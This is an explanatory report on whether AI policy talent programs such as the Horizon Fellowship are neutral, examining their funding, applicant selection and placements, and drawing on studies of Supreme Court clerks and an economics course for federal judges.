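# Are policy talent programs neutral? Measuring the influence of fellowships, referral networks and funder priorities

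## Talent programs and what they mean by neutrality

A policy talent program is an organization that recruits, trains, pays, places or recommends people for work in a policy field. In Washington, these programs usually place fellows. A fellow might have a doctorate in biology or ten years in software, and spends a year or two in a host office (a legislative office, federal agency, think tank or newsroom) while an outside nonprofit pays the salary. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs such fellowships for scientists, and TechCongress runs one for technologists. The host office gets skilled help at little or no cost, and the fellow gets a first job in a field that is hard to enter from outside.

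Policy talent programs usually describe themselves as suppliers of expertise with no agenda. Critics reply that the programs' funders have reasons for paying. People have had this argument about economics courses for US judges and about privately paid lawyers in the offices of state attorneys general. In AI policy, it has centered on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022.

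### How the Horizon Fellowship works

The fellowship is slightly older than the institute. In 2021 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) advertised for a first class of technology policy fellows. The grantmaker is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2022 it put $2,869,940 toward the class, divided among the fellows, some of their hosts and the program's running costs. It published the names of all fifteen fellows, of whom ten went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, three to executive agencies and two to the Senate.

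Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ran the project. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he traced the idea to his time hiring staff at CSET. People who knew the technology had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and he knew of few programs to send them to. He had no legal entity for the project, so Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to house it at first. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

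Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a repost of Horizon's call for applicants, gives the terms for the newest class. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time experience, get six months and a base salary of $78,000. Fellows get twelve months and $130,000. This year Horizon added a senior tier, which pays $190,000 or more, for people with roughly twelve or more years of experience. Everyone also receives a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. Second terms are possible, so a fellowship can last two years. In 2023 the two lower tiers paid $70,000 and $105,000. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle at the time that paying too much would attract people who would not work for a government salary afterwards.

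Applicants need knowledge of a technology but no background in policy. They answer written questions, do interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. Those admitted then spend about ten weeks in part-time remote training, which Rutgers University also advertised to its students. They learn how the federal government works and skills such as memo writing. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where the fellows meet dozens of people who already work on technology policy.

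Matching takes another two months. Fellows decide which hosts to pursue, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and runs practice interviews. Most fellows receive several offers, and nearly all find a place. Horizon then pays the salary and the host directs the work. Horizon now counts more than 100 fellows and alumni, and reports that over 90% of the alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

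### Who pays

*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile that the grant-search company Grantable built from tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 through 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that, or about 39%, in a single 2023 grant.

Roughly 59% came through sponsors of donor-advised funds, chiefly National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction and later recommends grants, but the public filing lists the charity, not the donor. Based on the filings, Moskovitz and Tuna's share could therefore be anywhere between about 40% and 98%.

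The top of that range is unlikely. The Chronicle's editors named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund among Horizon's supporters, but no grantmaker of that name appears in the filings, which may mean that some of the donor-advised money is Lonsdale's. Public records are not enough to work out how much Horizon depends on its first patron. Grantable puts Horizon's total assets in 2024 at $20.0 million, which should make the loss of any one grant easier to survive.

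### Five claims in one word

In November 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner published a critical report on Horizon, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon replied that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions." That statement is narrower than agenda neutrality, the idea that a program favors no policy outcome. Agenda neutrality consists of five claims that need different evidence.

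Neutrality of position means that the program backs no bill, rule or doctrine, in public or in the classroom. It is the easiest of the five to check from outside, because an organization that endorses bills leaves a record of it. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon does not impart positions to fellows. Testing that claim would require the reading lists and speaker roster or, better, the fellows' opinions before and after the program.

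A program has neutrality of selection if it does not screen applicants for their views. Horizon told the Examiner that it does no ideological screening. Even a program that keeps this promise can end up with a class that leans toward one view if its applicants do. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, and many of its members rank advanced AI among the most serious dangers to humanity. The movement's opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the cause area "Global catastrophic risks." People who browse that category are already worried about catastrophe, so the listing can bring them into Horizon's applicant pool without any screening.

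Neutrality of placement means the program does not steer people toward particular offices. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which is decent evidence against partisan steering. But a program could split its fellows evenly between the parties and still cluster them on the committees that will write AI law, so the count is poor evidence about steering by committee jurisdiction.

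Fellows and hosts choose each other, but Horizon makes many of the introductions, both within the fellowship and beyond it. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes a nine-month program that includes direct referrals to hiring managers, news of unadvertised jobs, and up to $100,000 per participant for things like unpaid policy work. Horizon decides who gets the money based on the career benefit it expects. These arrangements give Horizon's staff a good deal of discretion over who meets whom, though they don't amount to steering.

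The record is weakest on neutrality of topic, the claim that a program favors no problem over another. In one sense no program could satisfy it, since a fellowship in emerging technology favors emerging technology. The dispute is about which problems within the field get the people. The funder Open Philanthropy was explicit about the topic it favored. In *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for the 2023 class, it wrote that it wanted to help people "interested in our priority areas" gain experience of US policy work, and it named the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology as a top priority. It had filed the grant for the first class under biosecurity and under risks from advanced AI.

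The subjects the fellows then worked on look more mixed. Zwetsloot's examples for the Chronicle included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotech research in Russia. A director chose these examples, so a count of all fellows' work by subject would be better evidence.

Independence from funders is the last of the five. Zwetsloot called the relationship with Open Philanthropy hands-off from the beginning, and Horizon's written policy is to refuse donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Horizon also takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory for grant seekers. When Politico investigated the fellowship in 2023 (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*), an Open Philanthropy spokesperson denied any active role in screening, training or placement, even while the grantmaker housed the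 program.

The fundraising policy is a real but narrow constraint. It rules out a donor who wants a certain bill, but not one who wants more people in government thinking about engineered pandemics and has no view on which bills they should write. Open Philanthropy's stated purpose was of the second kind. A program can therefore be independent of its funder on every question of policy and still bring the funder's choice of subject into government.

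A talent program can be neutral in some respects and not in others. A fellowship might take no position on any bill, admit biologists without asking what they think, let them choose their own offices and never hear from its donors, yet accept only specialists in engineered pathogens. Offices that host its fellows will gain someone who can write a memo on the sale of synthetic DNA, but nobody extra who can write one on hospital staffing, so the fellowship favors a topic without favoring a policy. Conversely, a fellowship that calls itself conservative doesn't claim to select fellows neutrally, but it may leave them free to work on anything.

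Horizon's defenders often answer criticism by pointing to its political breadth, which is real. It runs a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank. According to Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), past participants have gone on to that group's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship as well as to Horizon's own programs. Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a board member. This breadth is a good answer to a charge of partisanship, but it doesn't show whether Horizon is neutral about which topics get attention, because Republicans and Democrats can work on the same risk.

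### From funder to policy

Funders often use the term "field-building" for spending meant to create a field's people, institutions and shared knowledge, as opposed to lobbying for one measure. Many steps separate such spending from a law or a rule, and each of the five claims can fail at a different step.

| Step | What happens | Claim that could fail | How it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority-setting | A funder chooses which problems get money and people | Topic | Money goes to one kind of risk and not to others |
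| Grant | The funder pays the program and later decides whether to renew | Independence | Staff avoid choices that might cost them the renewal |
| Admission | People hear of the program, apply and get in or do not | Selection | The program prefers certain views, or recruits where those views are common |
| Training | Fellows learn how policy works and meet people in the field | Position | Most of the speakers and readings come from one camp |
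| Matching | Fellows and host offices choose each other, with introductions | Placement | Introductions favor the offices that matter most to the funder |
| Work | The fellow writes memos, briefs members and helps draft bills | Position, topic | The fellow promotes the program's views, or raises its subjects at the expense of others |
| Later career | Alumni stay, hire and recommend others | Selection | Vacancies go to people from the same network |

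An office then still has to act, and colleagues, lobbyists or votes can stop what it does. Attribution means showing that a given actor caused an outcome, or a stated share of it, and it is much harder than showing that a single step leans one way.

A funder's priorities need not carry through to the work fellows do. Open Philanthropy paid for the first class of fellows out of concern for catastrophic risk, but one of them helped run the federal program of free COVID tests and masks because that was what the host office needed. A tilt can also persist through every stage without anyone intending it. If two in three applicants worry mainly about catastrophic AI risk, and both the program and the hosts choose by lottery, then about two in three of the people who arrive in government will have that worry, even though neither the program nor the hosts favored them.

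### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that a program changed something means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the program. Much of the confusion about fellowships comes from leaving out this comparison.

In an invented example, a program trains 20 fellows in biosecurity. A year later, 16 of them favor a law that would make companies check DNA orders for dangerous sequences, compared with 8 in a similar group of 20 congressional staff who never took part. This gap of 40 percentage points doesn't by itself show that the program persuaded its fellows to support the law. If a survey before the program had found that 14 of the fellows and 8 of the staff already favored it, 30 points of the gap would be a selection effect, a difference that existed before the program began. The other 10 points might be a treatment effect, a change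 in the fellows that the program caused, provided that their opinions would otherwise have held as steady as the staff's did.

A selection effect can still influence policy. If the program moved 14 supporters of the law into offices they would not otherwise have reached, it may have changed what those offices do without changing anyone's views. Measuring the program's influence therefore requires two separate counterfactuals: what the fellow would have thought and done without the program, and whom or what the host office would have relied on without the fellow.

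Most evaluations of talent programs reach neither. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended Horizon in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* after interviewing current and former fellows and others in Washington policy circles. By then the program had placed all of its fellows, more than 50 people, and the fellows interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is reasonable evidence that the program is well run. But the evaluators had no comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, and people who sought out a policy fellowship might well have entered public service without one. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

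### The shortage and who fills it

The case for programs like Horizon starts from a shortage of AI expertise among congressional staff, which is not seriously in doubt. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported in October that no House member appeared to have a personal staffer working only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first, and the post is itself a fellowship. In other offices, a staffer covers AI along with other subjects, and technical knowledge comes mostly from committee staff.

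The supply of AI talent to government has long been small too. Stanford HAI's *AI Ethics and Public Service* cited an older figure from the university's AI Index showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America went into government. Founders Pledge attributes the shortage to slow hiring and pay far below the private sector's.

The argument for these programs is that if government can't hire these people, someone else has to bring them in, or lawmakers will depend on the companies they are meant to oversee. Zwetsloot makes roughly this argument and adds that fellowships are a stopgap, because government needs permanent in-house capacity. Host offices do want the help. When Open Philanthropy planned the first class, it noted that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019, and that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each of its fellows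 in 2020. But host offices pay little or nothing for a fellow, so their demand is a loose measure of need.

Critics can accept all of this, because their argument is about attention. A congressional office has a few people and a few hours for any technical subject, and what reaches the member depends a lot on what the staff know and find urgent. A fellow who has studied bioweapons will notice the bioweapons clause in a draft bill and perhaps miss the one on tenant screening, even if the fellow is honest, able and fully under the host's direction. With a hundred such fellows, the critics argue, whoever decided which experts to supply has influenced which issues government considers. The Chronicle put a version of this to Zwetsloot, citing AI experts who thought Open Philanthropy's network focused too much on long-term risks and too little on present harms. He answered that fellows and hosts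 set their own agenda.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects instead to fellows working on any policy in which their funder has an interest, which he calls a conflict of interest. This objection would hold even if the fellows had no effect on which issues offices attend to.

Both of the main cases can be true at once. In practice, the difference between them depends mostly on the second counterfactual, which is what the office would have had without the fellow. If it would have left the role unfilled or relied on a lobbyist's briefing, a Horizon fellow with somewhat narrow concerns probably still leaves it better informed. If it would have taken a fellow from a broader program or found the money for a permanent employee, the narrowness is a larger part of what the program contributed. The answer must vary by office. Moran sits on none of the committees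 whose staff handle major AI legislation, and an unfilled role is a realistic guess for a member in that position. It is a much less realistic guess for a Senate committee that already has technical staff.

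## Who applies and who is admitted

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023), Zwetsloot said that Horizon's fellowship does not select for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. The early calls for applicants are hard to reconcile with his account.

### What the calls asked for

In 2021 Open Philanthropy announced the first class on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Apart from the right level of seniority, the first quality it listed for applicants was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities," ahead of fit for policy work and some knowledge of technology. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do now.

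In Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a question session on the same forum, the project team said it expected the program's training and placements to be much like those of TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships. One difference would be in selection, because the team was "particularly excited" about people who shared the grantmaker's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. Applicants also had to explain how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals, according to a prompt it later posted.

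Open Philanthropy used a looser criterion on its official application page. It asked for interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to the long-term effects of technology on society, so a virologist who had never thought about the far future could qualify.

For the second class, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" and asked for alignment with its priorities in "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks." Politico also found a Google document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. In the same document, it promised to value "ideological diversity" and did not ask for a particular worldview. By October 2023, that language no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page. The newest call, which Binghamton University reposted,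 lists subject expertise and a desire to work on hard problems in technology policy as criteria, and doesn't mention catastrophe or the long term.

A program can select for interest in catastrophic risk and still be ideologically diverse, since people who study the same danger can disagree about policy. But alignment with longtermist priorities sounds more like shared values than a specialty. Going by the dates, every fellow in office when Zwetsloot spoke to Politico had applied under one of these two calls. Open Philanthropy said it took no active part in screening, but the project team could have applied the funder's criterion on its own.

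It isn't clear how much the criterion mattered. Nearly everyone may have met the standard of "sufficient" alignment. The later change in wording might reflect a new rule or only a new description of the old one, and finding out would require the reviewers' scoring sheets from both periods.

### Who got in

Some Horizon fellows don't hold the view that critics suspect the program of selecting for. The Washington Examiner reported that fellows had published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation. It also quoted an unnamed person close to the institute who said the fellows held a wide range of opinions, including skepticism of effective altruism. This is good evidence that Horizon doesn't strictly screen for that view, but a few skeptical essays don't show how common skepticism is among the fellows.

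People who worry about AI catastrophe have made the opposite complaint about Horizon. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* warned others in the field that Horizon's people were not, on the whole, committed to reducing existential risk. The poster later added that some readers had had different experiences with a minority of them. One commenter guessed that Horizon deliberately mixes people who care about existential risk with people who simply want technology policy to go well. In *Samin's Shortform*, a thread on the same dispute, a commenter cited a review by Michael Dickens, who found Horizon's work not very relevant to reducing existential risk and put the chance that it does net harm at 55%.

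None of these people claimed to have seen the admissions files. But they would have liked a screen for concern about existential risk and were annoyed not to find one, which makes them more believable on this point than either Horizon or its critics. Their standard is demanding, though, and they would probably be disappointed by a class in which a third of the fellows put existential risk first, even if only a tenth of technologists in general did.

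### How a neutral rule produces a tilted class

A program that ignores applicants' views when choosing fellows still passes on any imbalance in views among its applicants, and that imbalance can be large. In an invented example, 1,000 experts are eligible for a fellowship, and 200 of them (20%) believe AI could cause a global catastrophe. The program's advertisement reaches half of the believers but only a tenth of the others, so 100 believers and 80 others see it. One in five people in each group then applies, which gives the program 20 applications from believers and 16 from others. If it picks fellows by lottery, believers will on average make up 20/36 of the class, or 56%.

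The believers applied at five times the rate of the others (10% versus 2%). More generally, if people who hold a view make up a share *p* of the field and apply at *r* times the rate of everyone else, their expected share of applicants is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

The field has 1 believer for every 4 others, and the fivefold gap in applications makes the ratio 5 to 4 among applicants, or 56% believers. If reviewers also admitted believers at one and a half times the rate of others, the ratio would rise to 7.5 to 4, and believers would be 65% of the class. But a class would also be 56% believers if the applicant pool matched the field and reviewers admitted believers at five times the rate of others. The makeup of a class is therefore not enough to determine whether the tilt came from recruitment or admissions. Small classes also vary by chance. Fifteen fellows drawn at random from a large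 pool that is 56% believers would include anywhere from 5 to 12 believers about 96% of the time.

Some of Horizon's advertising could produce a gap like this. Besides the Effective Altruism Forum, recruiters posted *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* on LessWrong, a forum whose members have discussed the dangers of advanced AI for many years. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board carried another listing, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, under AI safety, information security and biosecurity. But university career offices and general scholarship sites also advertised the program, and their readers are presumably more representative of the field as a whole. The overall effect on the applicant pool depends on how many applicants each channel brings in, which Horizon could learn by asking applicants where they heard of the fellowship.

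Referrals can preserve a tilt in the applicant pool after the advertising improves. Suppose the invented program advertises evenly the next year. Half of its applicants respond to the notices, and 20% of them are believers. Last year's fellows refer the other half. If 80% of the people referred by believers are believers, compared with 20% of those referred by other fellows, believers will still make up about 37% of all applicants.

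The wording of a call for applications can affect who applies, even if reviewers never use it to choose among applicants. Someone who thinks the far future is a distraction might read the 2021 criteria and not apply. Selecting for other traits, such as willingness to work for a government salary, which Zwetsloot described to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, can have a similar effect. An engineer who thinks AI could kill millions of people may accept a pay cut more readily than one who thinks AI needs better privacy rules.

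Opportunity Desk, a site that lists scholarships and fellowships, noted that Horizon used blind grading for application materials. This can reduce favoritism toward familiar names or prestigious universities. It does less to hide opinions, because applicants also answered questions about their motivations. Zwetsloot also told the Chronicle that he wanted fellows with a variety of perspectives. If he meant opinions as well as professions, Horizon would have to find out what applicants think.

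### Measuring applicants' views

The most direct test would be to survey every applicant. An outside researcher should run the survey and withhold the answers from the program until it has made its offers, since applicants would otherwise give the answers they think reviewers want. Comparing admitted and rejected applicants would show any preference in admissions, though researchers would need to allow for differences in experience and skill. Comparing all applicants with a sample of eligible experts would show how skewed the applicant pool is.

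Programs can also admit people without having reviewers choose among them. The economics course for US judges, for example, accepted people first come, first served. Admission then still depends on who hears about the program and is keen enough to apply early.

Researchers can do some of this without a program's help by coding what fellows have published. But many scientists have never written about policy, and the people who write most about AI risk tend to have strong opinions about it. An essay written before the application is evidence about selection, but one from the fellowship year may reflect the training or the host office. The Examiner gave no dates for the skeptical essays it mentioned.

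Campaign donations are another public source. The political scientist Adam Bonica used them to build an ideology score, the CFscore. His method first places candidates on a line from left to right according to how many donors they share, then places each donor according to the candidates he or she gave to, weighted by the amount given. Among US donors, the scale has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Liberals fall on the negative side, with Bill Clinton at −0.68.

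### The Supreme Court's clerks

Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, used these scores to study whether law clerks affect how US Supreme Court justices vote. Clerks are a useful comparison for policy fellows because they are recent graduates, usually working for a year, who research questions and write drafts for someone with far more power. But justices choose their own clerks, which makes the clerks' influence hard to isolate. A justice who is moving left may hire more liberal clerks and cast more liberal votes, even if the clerks have no effect on those votes.

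The researchers got around this by using the timing of hiring. Justices usually choose clerks well before the clerks start work, so the views of a new group reflect what the justice wanted at the time of hiring. For each justice, Bonica and colleagues compared the change in clerks' average score from one term to the next with the change in the justice's conservative votes:

Δ*votes* = β × Δ*clerks* + the justice's own trend + changes common to the whole Court that term + error

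Here β is the clerks' influence. The method works if justices don't anticipate departures from their own trends and hire clerks to match.

The data covered 66,209 votes from 1960 to 2009. Of 1,599 clerks, 72% had made a political donation, compared with about 5% of Americans. When a justice's clerks were one standard deviation more conservative, the justice's share of conservative votes rose by about 1 percentage point. Replacing a justice's most liberal group of clerks with the most conservative would produce about 4% more conservative votes, or roughly two more in every hundred votes cast.

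The same comparison gave 17% for cases that made the front page of The New York Times, 22% for cases that experts rated legally major, and 12% for closely divided cases. The influence should have been largest in minor cases if justices were handing off decisions they didn't care about, so the researchers cautiously concluded that clerks persuade justices.

The main result held up in most checks. Clerks who served one or two terms before or after a given term had no clear association with the justice's votes in that term, as one would expect if the clerks serving that term influenced the votes. A small survey of former clerks found that justices had hired them ten months ahead on average, a bit later than the design called for. But the estimate barely changed when the researchers used only cases argued from January on, after most of the next year's clerks had their offers. Another check, which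 predicted clerks' ideology from their law school, previous judge and gender, gave a similar estimate, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The scores have weaknesses. Few clerks had donated before their clerkships, so the researchers relied mostly on later donations and assumed that people's politics stay fairly stable. When they used only donations made within five years of the clerkship, the effect was slightly larger, at 1.2 points. The scores also leave out clerks who never donated. In a simulation that assumed these clerks were missing at random, the estimated true effect was nearer 2 points than 1.

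In *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2008), Peppers and Zorn collected the party affiliations of 532 former clerks and estimated that the clerks had about a third as much influence as the justices' own ideology. But Bonica and colleagues point out that researchers using this design could mistake a justice's changing views for the clerks' influence.

The clerk study suggests that who is selected for a fellowship can matter even when the boss knows much more than the staff. Bonica and colleagues note that politicians, unlike justices, may hire staff precisely for their expertise, so a fellow who is the only biologist in an office could have more influence than a clerk. But a clerk works closely with the justice and only a few colleagues, while a congressional fellow often reports to senior aides.

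The scores would be much less useful for checking Horizon's admissions, because they would place a Republican and a Democrat who both fear engineered pandemics far apart, and two Democrats who disagree about that danger close together. Counting host offices by party has the same problem. A measure based on donations to groups that take positions on AI would be more relevant, if enough fellows had made such donations.

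### What the programs have released

No AI policy fellowship appears to have published a survey of its applicants' views, whether of all applicants or only those admitted. The public record consists mainly of calls for applicants and the names and biographies of fellows. Outsiders could look up earlier writing or donations by the fellows named on Open Philanthropy's 2022 list or profiled on Horizon's website, but they would learn only about people who were admitted.

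New America, a Washington think tank, has gone further with a fellowship outside AI policy, which pays people to work on books and films. *Who Applied?* (Ayub, 2025) describes all 373 applicants for its 2026 class of ten fellows, covering their subjects, professions, locations, ages and genders, but not their political views. A quarter proposed projects on climate, science or technology, and "artificial intelligence" was among the most common keywords for the first time. Horizon could publish its applicants' subjects alongside those of the people it admitted without asking anyone for an opinion. Readers could then see whether a tilt toward biosecurity, for example, was already present among applicants.

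## How economics training changed the rulings of federal judges

No AI policy fellowship appears to have published a test of whether its training changes what fellows think. The best evidence on training comes from an economics course that nearly half of US federal judges took between 1976 and 1998. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) compared judges' rulings before and after the course and found that judges who took it used more economics in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and sentenced offenders more severely. The course probably did change rulings, but by how much is uncertain, and some of the most striking claims in earlier drafts are missing from the final version.

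### The course and its funders

Law and economics is a school of thought that evaluates legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. Henry Manne, one of its early promoters, ran the Law and Economics Center, which opened at the University of Miami in 1974 and is now at George Mason University. In 1976 the center began offering the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, usually called the Manne program.

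The course ran once or twice a year, with about twenty judges each time. It lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. Classes met six days a week, starting at nine in the morning and sometimes ending after ten at night. The center paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families.

Much of the money came from business and from conservative foundations. The Washington Post reported in 1980 that the center had 105 corporate contributors, and that some of them almost always had a case before a federal judge somewhere. *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*, a 2018 article in The Intercept about an earlier draft of the study, lists Exxon, Ford and Pfizer among the donors. Manne later recalled writing to eleven major corporations with a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust. Ten sent $10,000 each within a few weeks, and the eleventh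 soon followed.

Manne gave funders no say in which judges attended. Every federal judge could apply, and the center admitted them in the order they applied. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) give two reasons for this rule. Manne worried that critics would accuse him of recruiting judges whom particular donors wanted to reach, and he didn't want to seem to favor appeals judges over trial judges. From 1977 until the late 1980s, the course had more applicants than places, so later applicants had to wait for another session. Many Republican and Democratic appointees attended.

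The lecturers were also a broader group than the funding would suggest. They included Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the time, and Paul Samuelson, a prominent liberal. But Friedman taught more contentious material. According to a former director, he always started with the legalization of recreational drugs, while Samuelson lectured on whatever he liked, usually personal investing. George Priest, a Yale law professor who taught in the program regularly, wrote in 1999 that Manne kept liberal economists to unfamiliar topics, explaining that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." Another instructor, Armen Alchian, told a class that he was trying to change their view of the world.

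The program was therefore close to neutral in how its organizers selected judges, but much less neutral in what it taught. Some judges noticed the slant and learned from the course anyway. Robert Carter, a district judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy," but he credited the course with teaching him to measure the cost of a social good against the gain.

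### Difference-in-differences

A judge who votes against regulators more often after a course may have changed for other reasons. Federal judges in general became more conservative in economic cases during these years. Difference-in-differences accounts for such shared changes by subtracting the change in a comparison group over the same period.

In an invented example, some judges on a court take the course in 1980, while colleagues who applied later have to wait until 1983. The early group votes against agencies in 40% of cases in 1979 and 55% in 1981. The waiting group's rate rises from 44% to 49%. The early group alone would suggest an effect of 15 percentage points, and comparing the two groups in 1981 would suggest 6. The difference-in-differences estimate is (55 − 40) − (49 − 44) = 10 points.

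The estimate is right only if, without the course, the early group would have changed by the same 5 points as the waiting group. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. If the early judges were already turning against regulators and their figure would have risen by 12 points anyway, the course added only 3.

Ash and colleagues made this comparison for many judges and years at once, with a regression of the form:

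*outcome* = judge effect + court-by-year effect + γ × *after* + error

*After* is 0 until a judge attends the course and 1 from then on, and γ is the effect of the course. The judge effect controls for anything constant about a judge, such as legal education or the appointing president's party. The court-by-year effect controls for anything that affected every judge on a court in a given year, such as a new precedent or a run of weak cases from one agency.

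Comparing judges on the same court in the same year makes sense because they draw cases from the same pool. The circuit courts, which hear appeals, assign nearly all cases at random to panels of three judges. District courts, which hold trials, assign them at random among the judges in a courthouse. A judge who returned from Florida skeptical of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore couldn't choose to hear more EPA cases. Levy and Chilton, two legal scholars, did find signs of nonrandom assignment in four circuits in more recent years, but the study's main results held when the researchers excluded those circuits.

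The choice of comparison group matters more. Ash and colleagues used only judges who attended at some point, because those who never went already differed in their language and votes. The study therefore can't show how the judges who never went would have responded. The comparison is also best suited to short-run effects, since the judges who hadn't yet taken the course eventually did. Some of the comparison judges had already attended, so the researchers had to assume that the course was no longer changing their behavior.

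### Scoring the language of opinions

To measure economic reasoning, the researchers started with eleven terms, such as "transaction costs" and "marketplace," that the legal scholar Robert Ellickson had used to find law-and-economics articles. These terms are rare in judicial opinions, so simply counting them would give many opinions a score of zero.

They turned instead to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. An algorithm learns these numbers from the words that tend to appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. If "cost" were (3, 1), "price" (2, 1) and "jury" (−1, 3), the cosine would be 0.99 for "cost" and "price" and 0 for "cost" and "jury." Real embeddings use many more numbers per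 word. An opinion scores high if its words are, on the whole, close to those on Ellickson's list.

An opinion about electricity prices will score high whoever writes it, which is another reason the random assignment of cases is important. It's also not entirely clear what the score captures. The highest-scoring sentences in a sample included one on how firms in a concentrated market set prices, but also one on whether an injured worker who still had a job counted as totally disabled. The researchers built a second measure by training a model to recognize labor and regulation cases from their text. The two measures shared only about 1% of their variation. On the second measure, the short-run effect of the course was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

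### What changed after the course

The table gives the main estimates by Ash and colleagues, which cover up to six years before and after attendance for circuit judges and up to five for district judges. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors. The last two columns show how the estimates change under two other reasonable choices.

| Outcome | Main estimate | 95% interval | With judges who never attended | With every case counted equally |
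|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics language in circuit opinions (standard deviations) | +0.36 | 0.10 to 0.61 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Circuit votes against labor and environmental agencies (percentage points) | +16 | 3 to 29 | +10 | −1 |
| District court sentences that include prison (percentage points) | +6 | 1 to 12 | +4 | +7 |

The effect on language was strongest before 1987, when law and economics was still new to most judges. Over judges' whole careers, it was close to zero. Ash and colleagues think other judges caught up through their clerks, law schools and legal organizations. This would also explain why the effect disappears when judges who never attended the training are included in the comparison group. The explanation is plausible, but the finding on language depends on it.

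The agencies in the second row include the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces union rights. Early law-and-economics scholars criticized both environmental and labor regulation. An effect of 16 points would be very large for a course of two or three weeks. In the clerk study, by comparison, a group of clerks one standard deviation more conservative moved a justice's votes by about 1 point. An earlier draft, *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022), also reported that Democratic appointees accounted for most of the shift on regulation, and that the shift was largest among judges who had been relatively liberal before the course. We would expect this pattern if the course persuaded judges who didn't already agree with it.

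The agency result has two weaknesses, however. First, it depends on how the researchers weighted the votes. The main estimate gives each judge's year equal weight, so a vote by a judge with two agency votes in a year counts ten times as much as a vote by a colleague with twenty. When the researchers counted every vote equally, the effect disappeared. They attribute this partly to the later years, when courts were busier and the effect was smaller. But 78% of the votes in this sample date from before 1987, and the estimate for those years alone is hardly larger than the estimate for the whole period. The effect may instead have been concentrated among judges who rarely heard agency cases, which would make it less important for policy.

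The other weakness is an average that the manuscript doesn't explain. According to an appendix table, judges voted against these agencies 87% of the time, which looks far too high because agencies usually win most of their appeals. A rise of 16 points from 87% would also take the rate past 100%. Judges who later attended started a few points lower, but they would still have ended up close to 100%. The table may simply have a labeling error, but someone should check how the researchers coded the votes before relying on the size of this effect.

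The prison result is more consistent. All 24 versions in the appendix are positive and statistically significant, though some only at the 10% level. Average sentences also grew by about 20%, with an interval from roughly zero to 43%. The course spent little time on criminal law, but it taught judges to think about incentives, which may lead them to put more weight on deterrence.

Ash and colleagues also report that the rise in prison sentences was 8 points for non-drug crimes and 5 points for drug crimes, though the latter was not statistically significant. They connect the difference to Friedman's lectures on legalization. But the difference of about 3 points is only around half its standard error (treating the two estimates as independent), so the data don't show that the effects differed.

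### Choosing when to attend

The most serious threat to the study is that judges decided when to apply. A judge who was already losing patience with regulators might have signed up for a course known for its skepticism of regulation, and their later votes would then look like an effect of the course.

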